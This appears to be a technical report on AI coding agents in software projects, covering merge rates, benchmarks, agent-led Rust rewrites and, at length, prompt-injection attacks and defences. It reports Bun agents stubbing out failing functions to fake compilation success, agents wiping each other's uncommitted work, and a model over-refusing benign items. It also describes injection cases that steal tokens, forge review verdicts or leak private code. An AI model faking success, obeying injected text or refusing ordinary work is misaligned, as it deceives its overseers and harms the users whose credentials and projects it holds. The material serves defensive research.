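The paper concludes that agent failures were not the main driver of rejection, but this depends on including rejections with unknown causes. Without them, failures account for 126 of 236 rejections, or 53%. The true share could be well above or below half, because when a maintainer closes a pull request without comment, the record doesn't show whether the pull request was bad or the maintainer lost interest. Another study found that functional failures dominated among rejected pull requests with review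 comments, but that sample includes only those a reviewer thought worth discussing.

Pull requests from people, like those from agents, sometimes go unanswered. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which contributors who had abandoned pull requests most often blamed a lack of response from the project.

#### Size, review and time

Destefanis and colleagues found that larger changes were merged less often for every agent they examined. Splitting a change into smaller pull requests would probably make it easier to review, but large changes also tend to come from harder tasks, so splitting them may not raise the merge rate as much as the correlation suggests.

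*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for pull requests written by people, but a lower chance for those written by agents. This may be because people use comments to improve the change, whereas comments on an agent's pull request more often point to problems that nobody returns to fix.

It is hard to compare fairly how quickly projects decide pull requests. Long before agents, a 2014 study found that projects decided most pull requests within a day. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures the time from opening an agent's pull request to merging or closing it. This measure leaves out pull requests that are still open, so a project that decides easy cases quickly and ignores the rest would look fast.

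Merging is also a limited measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an examination of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. Counting the changes a project later reverses doesn't solve this, because projects also reverse changes when they redesign something.

### Benchmarks that grade the whole change

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so differences between users can't affect the result. For years the standard one was SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 checked issues, but it has lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI announced that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore score high from memory or low because of bad tests.

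Tests also miss much of what Ben looks for in a review. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Introducing FrontierCode* as a test of whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. In the second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a copy of a repository and one difficult issue, and works alone in a container. Its change must then pass tests the agent never saw, and is graded on a maintainer's list of criteria, which cover whether it works, breaks anything else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

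Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) compares models' scores on it, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 49.1%. Models still have a lot of room to improve at writing code that a maintainer would accept. This score does not predict the merge rate for ordinary work, which includes typo fixes as well as hard issues.

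### Two rewrites at the upper end

In 2026, engineers used agents to convert two large programs to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. One was Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs, and the other was the Copilot runtime, the scaffolding behind GitHub's agents.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
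| Time | 11 days to merge | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 128 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one to two years |

#### Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to convert Bun, which he created, from Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the result. After a trial on three files, the agents converted all 1,448.

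Each piece of code was written by one agent and reviewed by at least two others. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to look for faults. One caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

Sumner mostly changed the process instead of correcting code himself. When he asked the agents to get everything to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, a false success that a compiler can't detect. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand, and read much of the new code next to the old. The change added just over a million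 lines, too many for anyone to read carefully in the time.

Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and the agents neither skipped nor deleted any test. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the agent translated a Zig assertion into a Rust one that looks nearly identical. Rust removes that kind of assertion from release versions, which also removed an operation the program needed. In another, a placeholder an agent left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

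The Rust version is good enough for heavy use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the Rust version's unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

#### The Copilot runtime

GitHub moved the Copilot runtime to Rust more gradually. Each pull request replaced one component in the main version, so the old and new code ran side by side. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), there were 135 releases during the migration, and Toub himself spent roughly three weeks on it.

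GitHub advertised its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues connected the runtime to other programming languages and reviewed the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also lists human review among the methods. But the 128 pull requests totaled 800,000 lines, an average of about 6,250 each, and Jovanović notes that no human read every line. Much of the checking must therefore have come from the existing end-to-end tests, which ran against the new code throughout. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast when it ran as a separate program.

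Both projects had an advantage over most issues because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex points out that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and Bun's regressions are good examples. These rewrites show how much code agents can produce when tests can check it, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents can design something new.

### Several agents on one repository

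Agents that share a working folder can destroy each other's work with commands that would be reasonable for an agent working alone. About two minutes into the main conversion of Bun, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back, and a third ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

The usual solution is a worktree, an extra working folder with its own branch that shares the repository's history:

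```
git worktree add ../calendar-leap -b leap-year
```

Toub gave every agent session its own worktree and branch. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that 15 sessions worked in parallel on one component under a parent session. Sumner couldn't do this, because a separate copy of Bun for every agent would have filled the disk. He put 16 agents in each of four worktrees and told them not to use Git except to commit specific files, an arrangement that works only if every agent follows the instruction.

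*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis, counted 276 merges between Bun's branches. Sumner gives the number of commits as 6,502 in one place and 6,778 in another because the lower figure leaves out those merges.

Worktrees separate files but little else. They share one list of stashed changes, so `git stash pop` in one folder can bring in changes from another. Agents on the same machine also compete for memory, disk space and network ports. Some of Bun's tests start around 10,000 processes or use up every available connection. Sumner put limits on memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

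#### Conflicting edits and duplicated work

If two branches change the same lines, Git reports a conflict when somebody merges them, and an agent or a person has to resolve it. Conflicts in meaning are more dangerous because Git can't detect them. Suppose one agent restores the leap day in `dates.py`, while another notices wrong week numbers and adds a day in `weeks.py`. Both branches could pass their own tests and merge without Git reporting a conflict, but the calendar would then count the day twice. Running the full tests on the combined code is the best way to catch this.

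Agents also waste effort by solving the same problem twice, and duplicates were among the main reasons for rejection in Ehsani and colleagues' study. Before starting, an agent should look for open pull requests that mention the issue, then assign the issue to its account so others can see it is taken. Two agents may still check at the same time and both find the issue free. With many agents, having one program hand out the tasks is more reliable. For Bun, a script saved the compiler errors to a file, grouped them by component and divided them among the 64 agents.

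## Letting an agent read text written by strangers

Before an agent starts on Ana's leap-year bug, it reads issue 41, the comments below it and any pull requests that mention it. Anyone with a GitHub account can write this kind of text. If a stranger includes an instruction and the agent follows it, the stranger is in effect using Ana's agent, along with its tools and credentials. This attack is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require a stolen password or a flaw in GitHub's software.

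### Why models confuse instructions with data

The user's task, the standing instructions and everything the agent has read so far reach the model as a single sequence of text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on this: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". For example, when an agent in the VS Code editor looks up an issue, the editor adds the issue's text to the conversation, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*.

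Scaffolding usually marks which parts of a model's input came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. This makes a model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't prevent it. Programmers can fully prevent command injection, the fault that exposed tokens through branch names, by passing text to the shell as data so that the shell won't execute it, but there is no reliable equivalent for language models.

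A model also can't ignore every instruction in an issue, because good bug reports contain instructions. "Open the week view and go to 5 March" comes from a stranger, but the agent has to follow it to reproduce the bug. The model must judge which instructions serve Ana's task, and an attacker can write one that only appears to serve it.

### Where strangers can write

- **Issues, pull requests and comments.** Outsiders write them, and the maintainers' own agents read them.
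- **README files.** A project's maintainers write the README, its introductory page, and visitors' agents read it. An attack there harms the project's users.
- **Web pages.** Agents read these for documentation. According to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*, the security team Unit 42 reported on 5 December 2026 that 531 domains served the same file, with instructions for coding agents to copy a project's whole history to an unknown Git server. Nearly all the sites were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting company, so one operator is probably behind them. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent complied.
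- **Tool results.** Program output can include text from anywhere. In the 0DIN demonstration, which Udinmwen (2026) also covers in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, Claude Code ran the attacker's instructions while trying to fix an error.

People write issues and READMEs in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub converts into a formatted page. Most agents receive the raw text, which can contain things the page doesn't show. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories for four techniques for hiding text.

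| Technique | How it hides text | Repositories using it | With text aimed at agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | GitHub never displays them | 88,983 | 105 |
| CSS styling | Makes text invisible on sites that apply it; GitHub removes it | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | Spells out a message in characters that have no visible shape | 1,777 | 1 |
| White LaTeX | Prints a formula in the page's background colour | 29 | 0 |

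Many demonstrations of prompt injection use invisible Unicode characters, but almost all of the README cases were innocent, such as emoji codes and Persian spelling. An HTML comment is easier to write and attracts less suspicion. Projects have long put guidance in HTML comments in their issue templates, where a person filling in the form can read it but later readers of the issue don't see it.

### A search of 142.7 million items

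Nakibly and Babo also carried out the first large count of text aimed at agents and hidden in issues, pull requests and comments. They collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They then added about 47.6 million items, including comments, dating back to August 2025. These came from GH Archive, an incomplete public record of GitHub activity.

They first tried searching one month of activity for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed output from review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. They therefore searched for concealment instead of particular words:

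1. A program extracted HTML comments and discarded the markers that well-known bots leave. This left 4,902,477 items with hidden text, or 3.4%.
2. A fast model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at an AI system, and a stronger model kept 13,141.
3. The researchers compared the hidden text with each project's templates, because GitHub copies a template into every new issue or pull request. In 7,890 items, all the hidden text came from a template.
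4. They checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, in 435 repositories.

That is 16 per million items, close to the 13 per million pages in an earlier study of the open web. Very little of it was hostile.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
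| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A ban on editing the section that a person must write |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An attempt to obtain the agent's token |

Project owners, members and lead developers wrote 94% of the text in the first row, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. An example from the harmless categories shows that agents can follow hidden instructions. The `fleetdm/fleet` project's template contains a hidden request for any agent that fills it in to name its tool and model. In the one pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the agent had done so.

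The rate more than doubled over the four months with complete data, from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Projects coordinating their own agents account for almost all of the increase. Attacks show no sign of growth. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and 11 of the 15 in June came from one account on one day.

#### The 43 attacks

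Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. People with no association with the targeted project wrote 29 of the attacks. Another 13 came from repository owners' accounts. Eleven of these were copies of a bait issue that one account filed in its own repositories, requiring any agent that took the job to star all of the account's projects first.

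The attackers had three kinds of goal:

- **Stealing secrets (19 attacks).** An issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Its hidden part addressed the agent that finds duplicate issues, and directed it to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might publish it.
- **Using the agent for a side job (16).** The owner of a small Discord game bot has an agent implement players' requests. One request for a new command included a secret award of a million points to the player who asked.
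- **Forging the agent's verdict (8).** In a Microsoft project, a report contained a fake note claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue, with orders to let it through the project's check.

More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project runs, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files. The attackers' accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, and six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Some of the 43 attacks may therefore have been research, but the services could have received real secrets.

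On 10 November 2026, the hidden text of 34 attacks was still online. Only one targeted project had removed an attack. Some others had closed the issue, but a closed issue still contains the text, so the next agent that looks it up can read it.

The true number of attacks is certainly higher, because the study excludes instructions in plain view and the archive captured only a small fraction of comments. The models in the second step could also have missed some attacks. The 2% is therefore the share of hidden text aimed at AI that was hostile, and doesn't measure how much of all prompt injection on GitHub is hidden.

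### When an injected instruction can leak data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out a rule for recognising dangerous combinations. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

Willison's rule is useful at the design stage because it doesn't require anyone to predict how an attacker will word the instruction, but it covers only theft. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the goal was a side job or a forged verdict, and neither necessarily requires private data or an outside connection. An agent that doesn't meet the rule's conditions for theft can therefore still approve something it shouldn't.

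#### The GitHub MCP server, May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, showed how a public issue could lead an agent to leak information from private repositories. In the demonstration, a user with a public and a private repository had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asked the agent to look at the issues in the public repository. One issue contained instructions to collect information from the user's other repositories. The agent did so and put private details in a pull request on the public repository.

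Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a single MCP server provided all three conditions. It could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and open public pull requests. According to Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack did not exploit a bug in the server, and the agent could reach the private data because it worked through the user's account. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, though the user would need another token for private work.

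The researchers called the problem architectural. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that users could avoid it by reviewing each action carefully before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

#### Copilot CLI, October 2026

Heaton describes a test in which the security company Adversa AI asked Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, to read one web page. The agent was in autopilot mode, so it didn't stop for approval. The page contained hidden instructions, scrambled so that safety filters couldn't read them, and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded the instructions and adopted them as its own plan. The contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep production passwords, reached Adversa's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that they had been sent.

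This fits Willison's rule. The secrets file was private, a stranger could have written the page, and the agent could contact any server. Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped the theft.

The result depended heavily on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. When a user leaves model selection on Auto, Copilot picks the model, and Adversa says the user doesn't see which one. Two people could therefore give the same command with very different levels of risk.

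GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, saying the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This argument has some merit, since Copilot has to read web pages to be useful and no filter will catch every hostile one. But users couldn't have seen the instructions by looking at the page, and the outcome depends on the model, which users on Auto don't choose. GitHub also takes more responsibility for its cloud agent, removing hidden text and restricting internet access by default.

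#### Azure DevOps, July 2026

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's other platform for hosting code and tracking work. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported in July that instructions hidden on the platform could make coding agents access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. As with the GitHub MCP server, the attacker didn't need access to the data because the agent already had access.

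Microsoft also owns GitHub, but other companies' agents have the same weakness. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack in which PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, followed them, collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace and sending them out through its browser. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, a flaw through which a public issue could make an automated GitHub job leak private code.

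### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub removes hidden characters, including HTML comments, before it passes issues and comments to Copilot cloud agent. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline with and without the HTML comments. One of their five models followed eight of the attacks with the HTML comments present and none with them removed.

Removing all hidden text also removes the 98% that is harmless. In one project, `aidevops`, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that posted first takes the job. Without those comments, two agents could take the same job. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so the agent sees hidden text from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders. Such a filter should let through text from the project's own templates, because that text appears under an outsider's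 name when an outsider opens a pull request.

Projects that use hidden markers should also check who posted each one, because anyone who can comment can type one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attacker who had copied a real marker, and they didn't check whether the projects' software verifies the author. A label that only maintainers can set is a safer way to grant permission.

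A filter for hidden text can't stop an instruction in plain view. A project could use a second model to look for hostile text, but the study suggests that this would produce far too many false alarms. After the template check, 1,019 items still had the stronger model's "attack" label, and only 32 of them were attacks. The model had labelled the other 11 attacks as mere attempts to steer an agent's writing. Blocking every item labelled "attack" would have stopped about 31 other items for each attack it caught, and still missed about a quarter of the attacks.

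### Ignoring comments from outsiders

Copilot cloud agent starts work only for people with write access to the repository, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. This simple rule blocks much untrusted text without relying on a model's judgement.

An agent that sees only Ana's and Ben's comments can miss useful information. Suppose the user who reported the missing leap day later comments that the day is missing only in the week view. The agent won't see this unless Ana or Ben repeats it. Either of them could copy the useful part into their own comment, which also means one of them has read it.

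Ignoring outsiders' comments doesn't protect the agent when a maintainer assigns it an issue that a stranger wrote. Of the 43 attacks in the study, 39 were in issues and 4 in pull requests, so this rule would have stopped none of them. The study saw too few comments to show that attackers avoid them. Still, a maintainer who assigns an issue should at least look at its raw text, which is visible in the edit view.

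An agent that sorts new issues can't use this defence, because its job is to read what strangers write. Attackers in the study targeted this kind of agent most often.

### Training models to resist

In the replay, each model faced each of the 43 attacks once, playing the kind of agent that the attack targeted. Its tools were imitations that recorded its requests without executing them.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
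|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five models. Small models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, because they are cheap. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against issue-sorting agents. Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only about a fifth of the attempts to steal secrets, possibly because stealing a token looks more suspicious than applying a wrong label.

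The drawback of resisting injections is most obvious for Claude Opus 5.5, which gave no answer to about half of the items. Not answering stops the attack, but it also lets a stranger prevent the agent from handling an issue. Opus still refused six items after the researchers had removed the hidden text, and Sonnet refused four. Haiku often achieved the best outcome, completing its normal task while warning about the injection.

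Zero successes in 43 single attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, if these attacks are typical. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 7%, ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. At the 50% that Adversa measured for one model in Copilot CLI, four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that refuses a text once will probably refuse it again, but an attacker can change the wording.

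Attacks succeeded even more often in another repeated test. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, by rulestack, reports that the company Forever Security planted instruction files for agents through a web page, which can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Codex followed the planted instructions in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half. Scaffolding normally treats such files as the user's standing instructions, so training a model to distrust tool results may not help. The scaffolding should load instruction files only from folders the user has approved.

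These rates come from different attacks and setups, so they can't be used to rank the models. They show that the most capable agents of 2026 still follow some injected instructions, so a project shouldn't rely on the model alone to resist them.

### Removing one of the three conditions

#### Private data

If Ana's repository is public, its code isn't secret, so the private data is mainly her passwords, tokens and other projects. She can keep those off the agent's machine and give the agent a token that works only for that repository. The agent then can't use her private projects as examples or run tests that need production data, but this is a small loss for most bug fixes.

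Administrators can also specify files that Copilot CLI shouldn't read. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that the program now respects these exclusions for Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub promises that Copilot won't use an excluded file as context. This is narrower protection than a sandbox, which can also stop a shell command from reading the file and sending it elsewhere.

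#### A way out

An allowlist can block most outside servers, but an agent that works on GitHub still has to write there. GitHub (2025) therefore added a check to its MCP server that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. The check is free and can stop an agent from pasting a token into a public comment, but it looks for credentials and would miss the ordinary private information in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

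Fully closing off a way for data to leak can mean giving up a feature. In June 2025, the researcher Omer Mayraz found that hidden instructions could make Copilot Chat, GitHub's chat assistant, leak secrets and private code, as BeyondMachines reports. The assistant had the permissions of the person asking the question, according to *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025). The data left through image requests, which used GitHub's own servers and so got past its restrictions on outside addresses. GitHub fixed this by turning off all images in the chat, including harmless ones.

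#### Untrusted text

An agent that works only from Ana's own instructions and code avoids most strangers' text, but it can't read bug reports or look up documentation. For many tasks, it is better to have a model read the text and a program carry out the actions.

For Ana's issue-sorting agent, the model would get the text of the new issue but no token, shell or network access beyond its connection to the provider. It would have to return one of five labels. An ordinary program would check that the answer is one of the five and then apply the label with a token that can only write to issues. A hostile issue could still get the wrong label, but it couldn't make the model run a command or leak a secret it was never given. The label should never be enough on its own to pass a security check, since a stranger can influence it. This design is less flexible, because the model can't write its own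 questions to the reporter or search the code for a function the reporter mentions.

Fixing a bug is harder to divide up in this way. Nakibly and Babo cite work on designs that separate the flow of control from the flow of data. In these designs, the system sets the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Strangers' text can then supply values, such as a date, but can't add a step. This suits a task like "summarise the new issues and save the summary". When an agent looks for the cause of a bug, each step depends on what it found in the last one, so a fixed plan would rarely work. The agent has to read the report and choose its own commands, so it is especially important to limit the secrets it can reach and the places it can send them.

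## Running agents automatically on platform events

Ana can start an agent each time she needs one, or she can have GitHub start it through an agentic workflow, which is a workflow with an agent as one of its steps. The workflow runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue, a comment or a failed test, or at a set time of day. Ana may not be watching when it runs, and a stranger may start it by opening an issue or posting a comment.

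### From a new issue to a label

Ana's triage agent, for example, labels each new issue in `calendar` and asks for missing details. Her first attempt at a workflow file might look like the one below, which uses an invented action called `example/agent`. An action is a ready-made workflow step that someone has published for others to use.

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
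  issues: write
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - uses: example/agent@v1
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        with:
          api-key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
          prompt: |
            Label this issue and ask for any missing details.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Text: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
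```

When a stranger opens issue 58, the following happens:

1. **Trigger.** GitHub records the event, including the issue's title, text and author, and finds that it matches the `on` section of Ana's file.
2. **Runner.** GitHub assigns the job to a temporary machine, which downloads the code.
3. **Permissions.** GitHub creates a workflow token that can read the code and write to issues. It also sends the machine `MODEL_KEY`, Ana's key for the company that provides the model.
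4. **Prompt.** The runner replaces each expression inside `${{ }}` with its current value, so the stranger's title and text now come directly after Ana's instruction.
5. **Action.** The agent works through its loop and uses `gh` to add a label and post a question.

Nobody is there to approve commands during the run, so the scaffolding has to accept them all or follow fixed rules.

The stranger's text enters through the last two lines of the file. The agent that reads it has a shell, a token that can edit every issue in the project, and the model key. As GitHub's *Under the hood* explains, everything in a job normally runs in one trust domain, so the agent can read both credentials. If the agent follows an instruction injected into the issue, it could close other people's issues or post the model key in a public comment. The token expires when the job ends, but the model key works until Ana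 replaces it, and anyone who has it can run up charges on her account.

When a stranger opens a pull request from a fork, GitHub by default gives the workflows it triggers a read-only token and no secrets, because they may run the stranger's code. An issue is only text, so GitHub lets workflows triggered by one use all the permissions and secrets in the workflow file. That was reasonable when most workflows only copied or searched the text, but an agent may act on it.

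### Two searches for vulnerable workflows

Two studies from May 2026 looked for this weakness in real projects. For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their program traces whether text that an outsider controls can reach an agent's prompt, and what the agent or a later step could then do with it. It flagged 519 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable. At most 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed vulnerability, since one workflow can contain more than one.

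A vulnerability counts as confirmed if an outsider could exploit it through ordinary issues, pull requests or comments, without being able to change the workflow files or the repository's settings. By this standard, 496 of the program's 519 findings were confirmed. This precision of 95.6% means that the program raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerable workflows the program missed. Of the 496, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers gave priority to reporting 187 of these and received 26 responses from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the paper was written. These 24 are the best outside confirmation, because maintainers know how their own projects work. The lack of a response in the other cases is weak evidence about whether the findings were right.

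Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways for a stranger's text to cause harm. It can influence how the agent uses its own tools ("prompt-to-agent"), as it could in Ana's workflow, or it can influence an answer that a later script uses ("prompt-to-script"). Their example of both is a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. The workflow put the text of each new issue into an agent's prompt, and a second job applied the labels that the agent returned. A setting allowed any GitHub user to start the agent.

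Published actions rarely restrict who can start an agent. The researchers analysed 1,033 actions from GitHub's AI category and related searches. They classed 160 as agents and another 572 as simpler tools that use a language model, usually just to return text. Only 21 of the 1,033 explicitly controlled who could start them. Workflow authors can add this check themselves, but they first have to notice that it is missing.

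In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) went beyond tracing data to look for attacks that work end to end. They call a workflow hijackable if it puts an outsider's text into the prompt, has credentials available while it runs, and lets the agent disclose them. They found 4,174 hijackable workflows on GitHub and eight hijackable templates on n8n, an automation platform.

The GitHub workflows rely on 15 widely used actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. An average of 278 workflows use each action, so a vendor that fixes one may protect hundreds of projects. Fendley and colleagues reported all their findings to the vendors. Many vendors acknowledged them, some released fixes, and GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake paid bounties.

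This total is more than eight times that of Wang and colleagues, even though it counts only cases with a working attack. Fendley and colleagues may have searched more workflows, or Wang and colleagues' program may have missed many. Both totals count opportunities for an attack, not projects that have been attacked.

### From an issue to a published package

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with an instruction injected into an issue, which an agent read during triage. The attack then altered the project's cache of downloaded files. This compromised the workflow that builds releases and made it possible to publish a package without authorisation. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of the attack by the security company Snyk, which calls it Clinejection.

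The triage agent could cause this damage without permission to publish anything. A workflow triggered by an issue runs on the repository's default branch, and the project's other workflows can load a cache saved there. The release workflow therefore used files that a much less trusted job could change. Narrowing the triage agent's token would not necessarily have prevented this, because the attack relied on the cached files instead of the token. It is safest for a release workflow to load no cache. Releases then take longer to build, but they happen far less often than test runs.

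### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub offers its own system for running agents this way, called GitHub Agentic Workflows. It opened a technical preview in February and a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). Rojas (2026) reports that the system became generally available on 28 October for all repositories on github.com. The maintainer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and instructions in plain English below. A compiler turns the file into a standard workflow, so an organisation's existing rules for runners still apply.

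*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three such workflows that Microsoft's .NET team uses to deal with failing tests in `dotnet/runtime`. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failures and files issues. Another reads those issues and opens draft pull requests, or asks the code's owners for help when it can't find a fix. Each day, a third reviews their work and proposes changes to their instructions. For example, after maintainers rejected an agent's change to a cryptography test, the third agent proposed a rule to send such cases to the people responsible for that code. Maintainers reviewed and merged a pull request with the new rule.

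GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and misuse the channels it is allowed to use. GitHub therefore keeps secrets away from the agent, holds every change until the agent has finished, and logs activity wherever data passes between components.

Ana's workflow could look like this in the new system, with a new comment as the trigger:

```
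---
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    max: 2
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the new comment. If it changes what kind of issue this is,
correct the labels. If important details are missing, ask for them.
```

The `safe-outputs` section lists the changes that the agent may propose.

### One comment, layer by layer

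Suppose Ana has also set the workflow to accept comments from outsiders, because they write most of the bug reports. A stranger comments on issue 41 that the leap day is missing only in the week view, and includes an instruction for the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the security layers the comment has to pass through.

1. **Compilation.** The compiler checks Ana's file before any comment arrives. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects files that give the agent write permissions or use wildcards in the list of allowed domains. It also ties each action to one exact version, so a later change to the action has no effect on the workflow.
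2. **Role check.** A small job checks whether the commenter has a role that the workflow accepts. If not, GitHub skips all the other jobs. Here, Ana's setting lets the stranger through.
3. **Sanitising.** A program changes @-mentions so that they don't notify anyone, cuts very long text, and replaces links to unapproved domains with "(redacted)". It also swaps the angle brackets of HTML tags for round ones. A hidden HTML comment therefore still reaches the agent in altered form, whereas GitHub removes such comments for Copilot cloud agent. An instruction in plain English passes unchanged.
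4. **Agent job.** The agent starts in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall lets it contact only the domains on an allowlist.
5. **Credential proxies.** The agent has no model key. It sends its requests to a proxy in a separate container, which adds the key and forwards them to the model provider. Similarly, a gateway holds the GitHub token, runs the GitHub MCP server and offers the agent only approved tools. If the injected instruction is to print the key or the token, the agent has neither.
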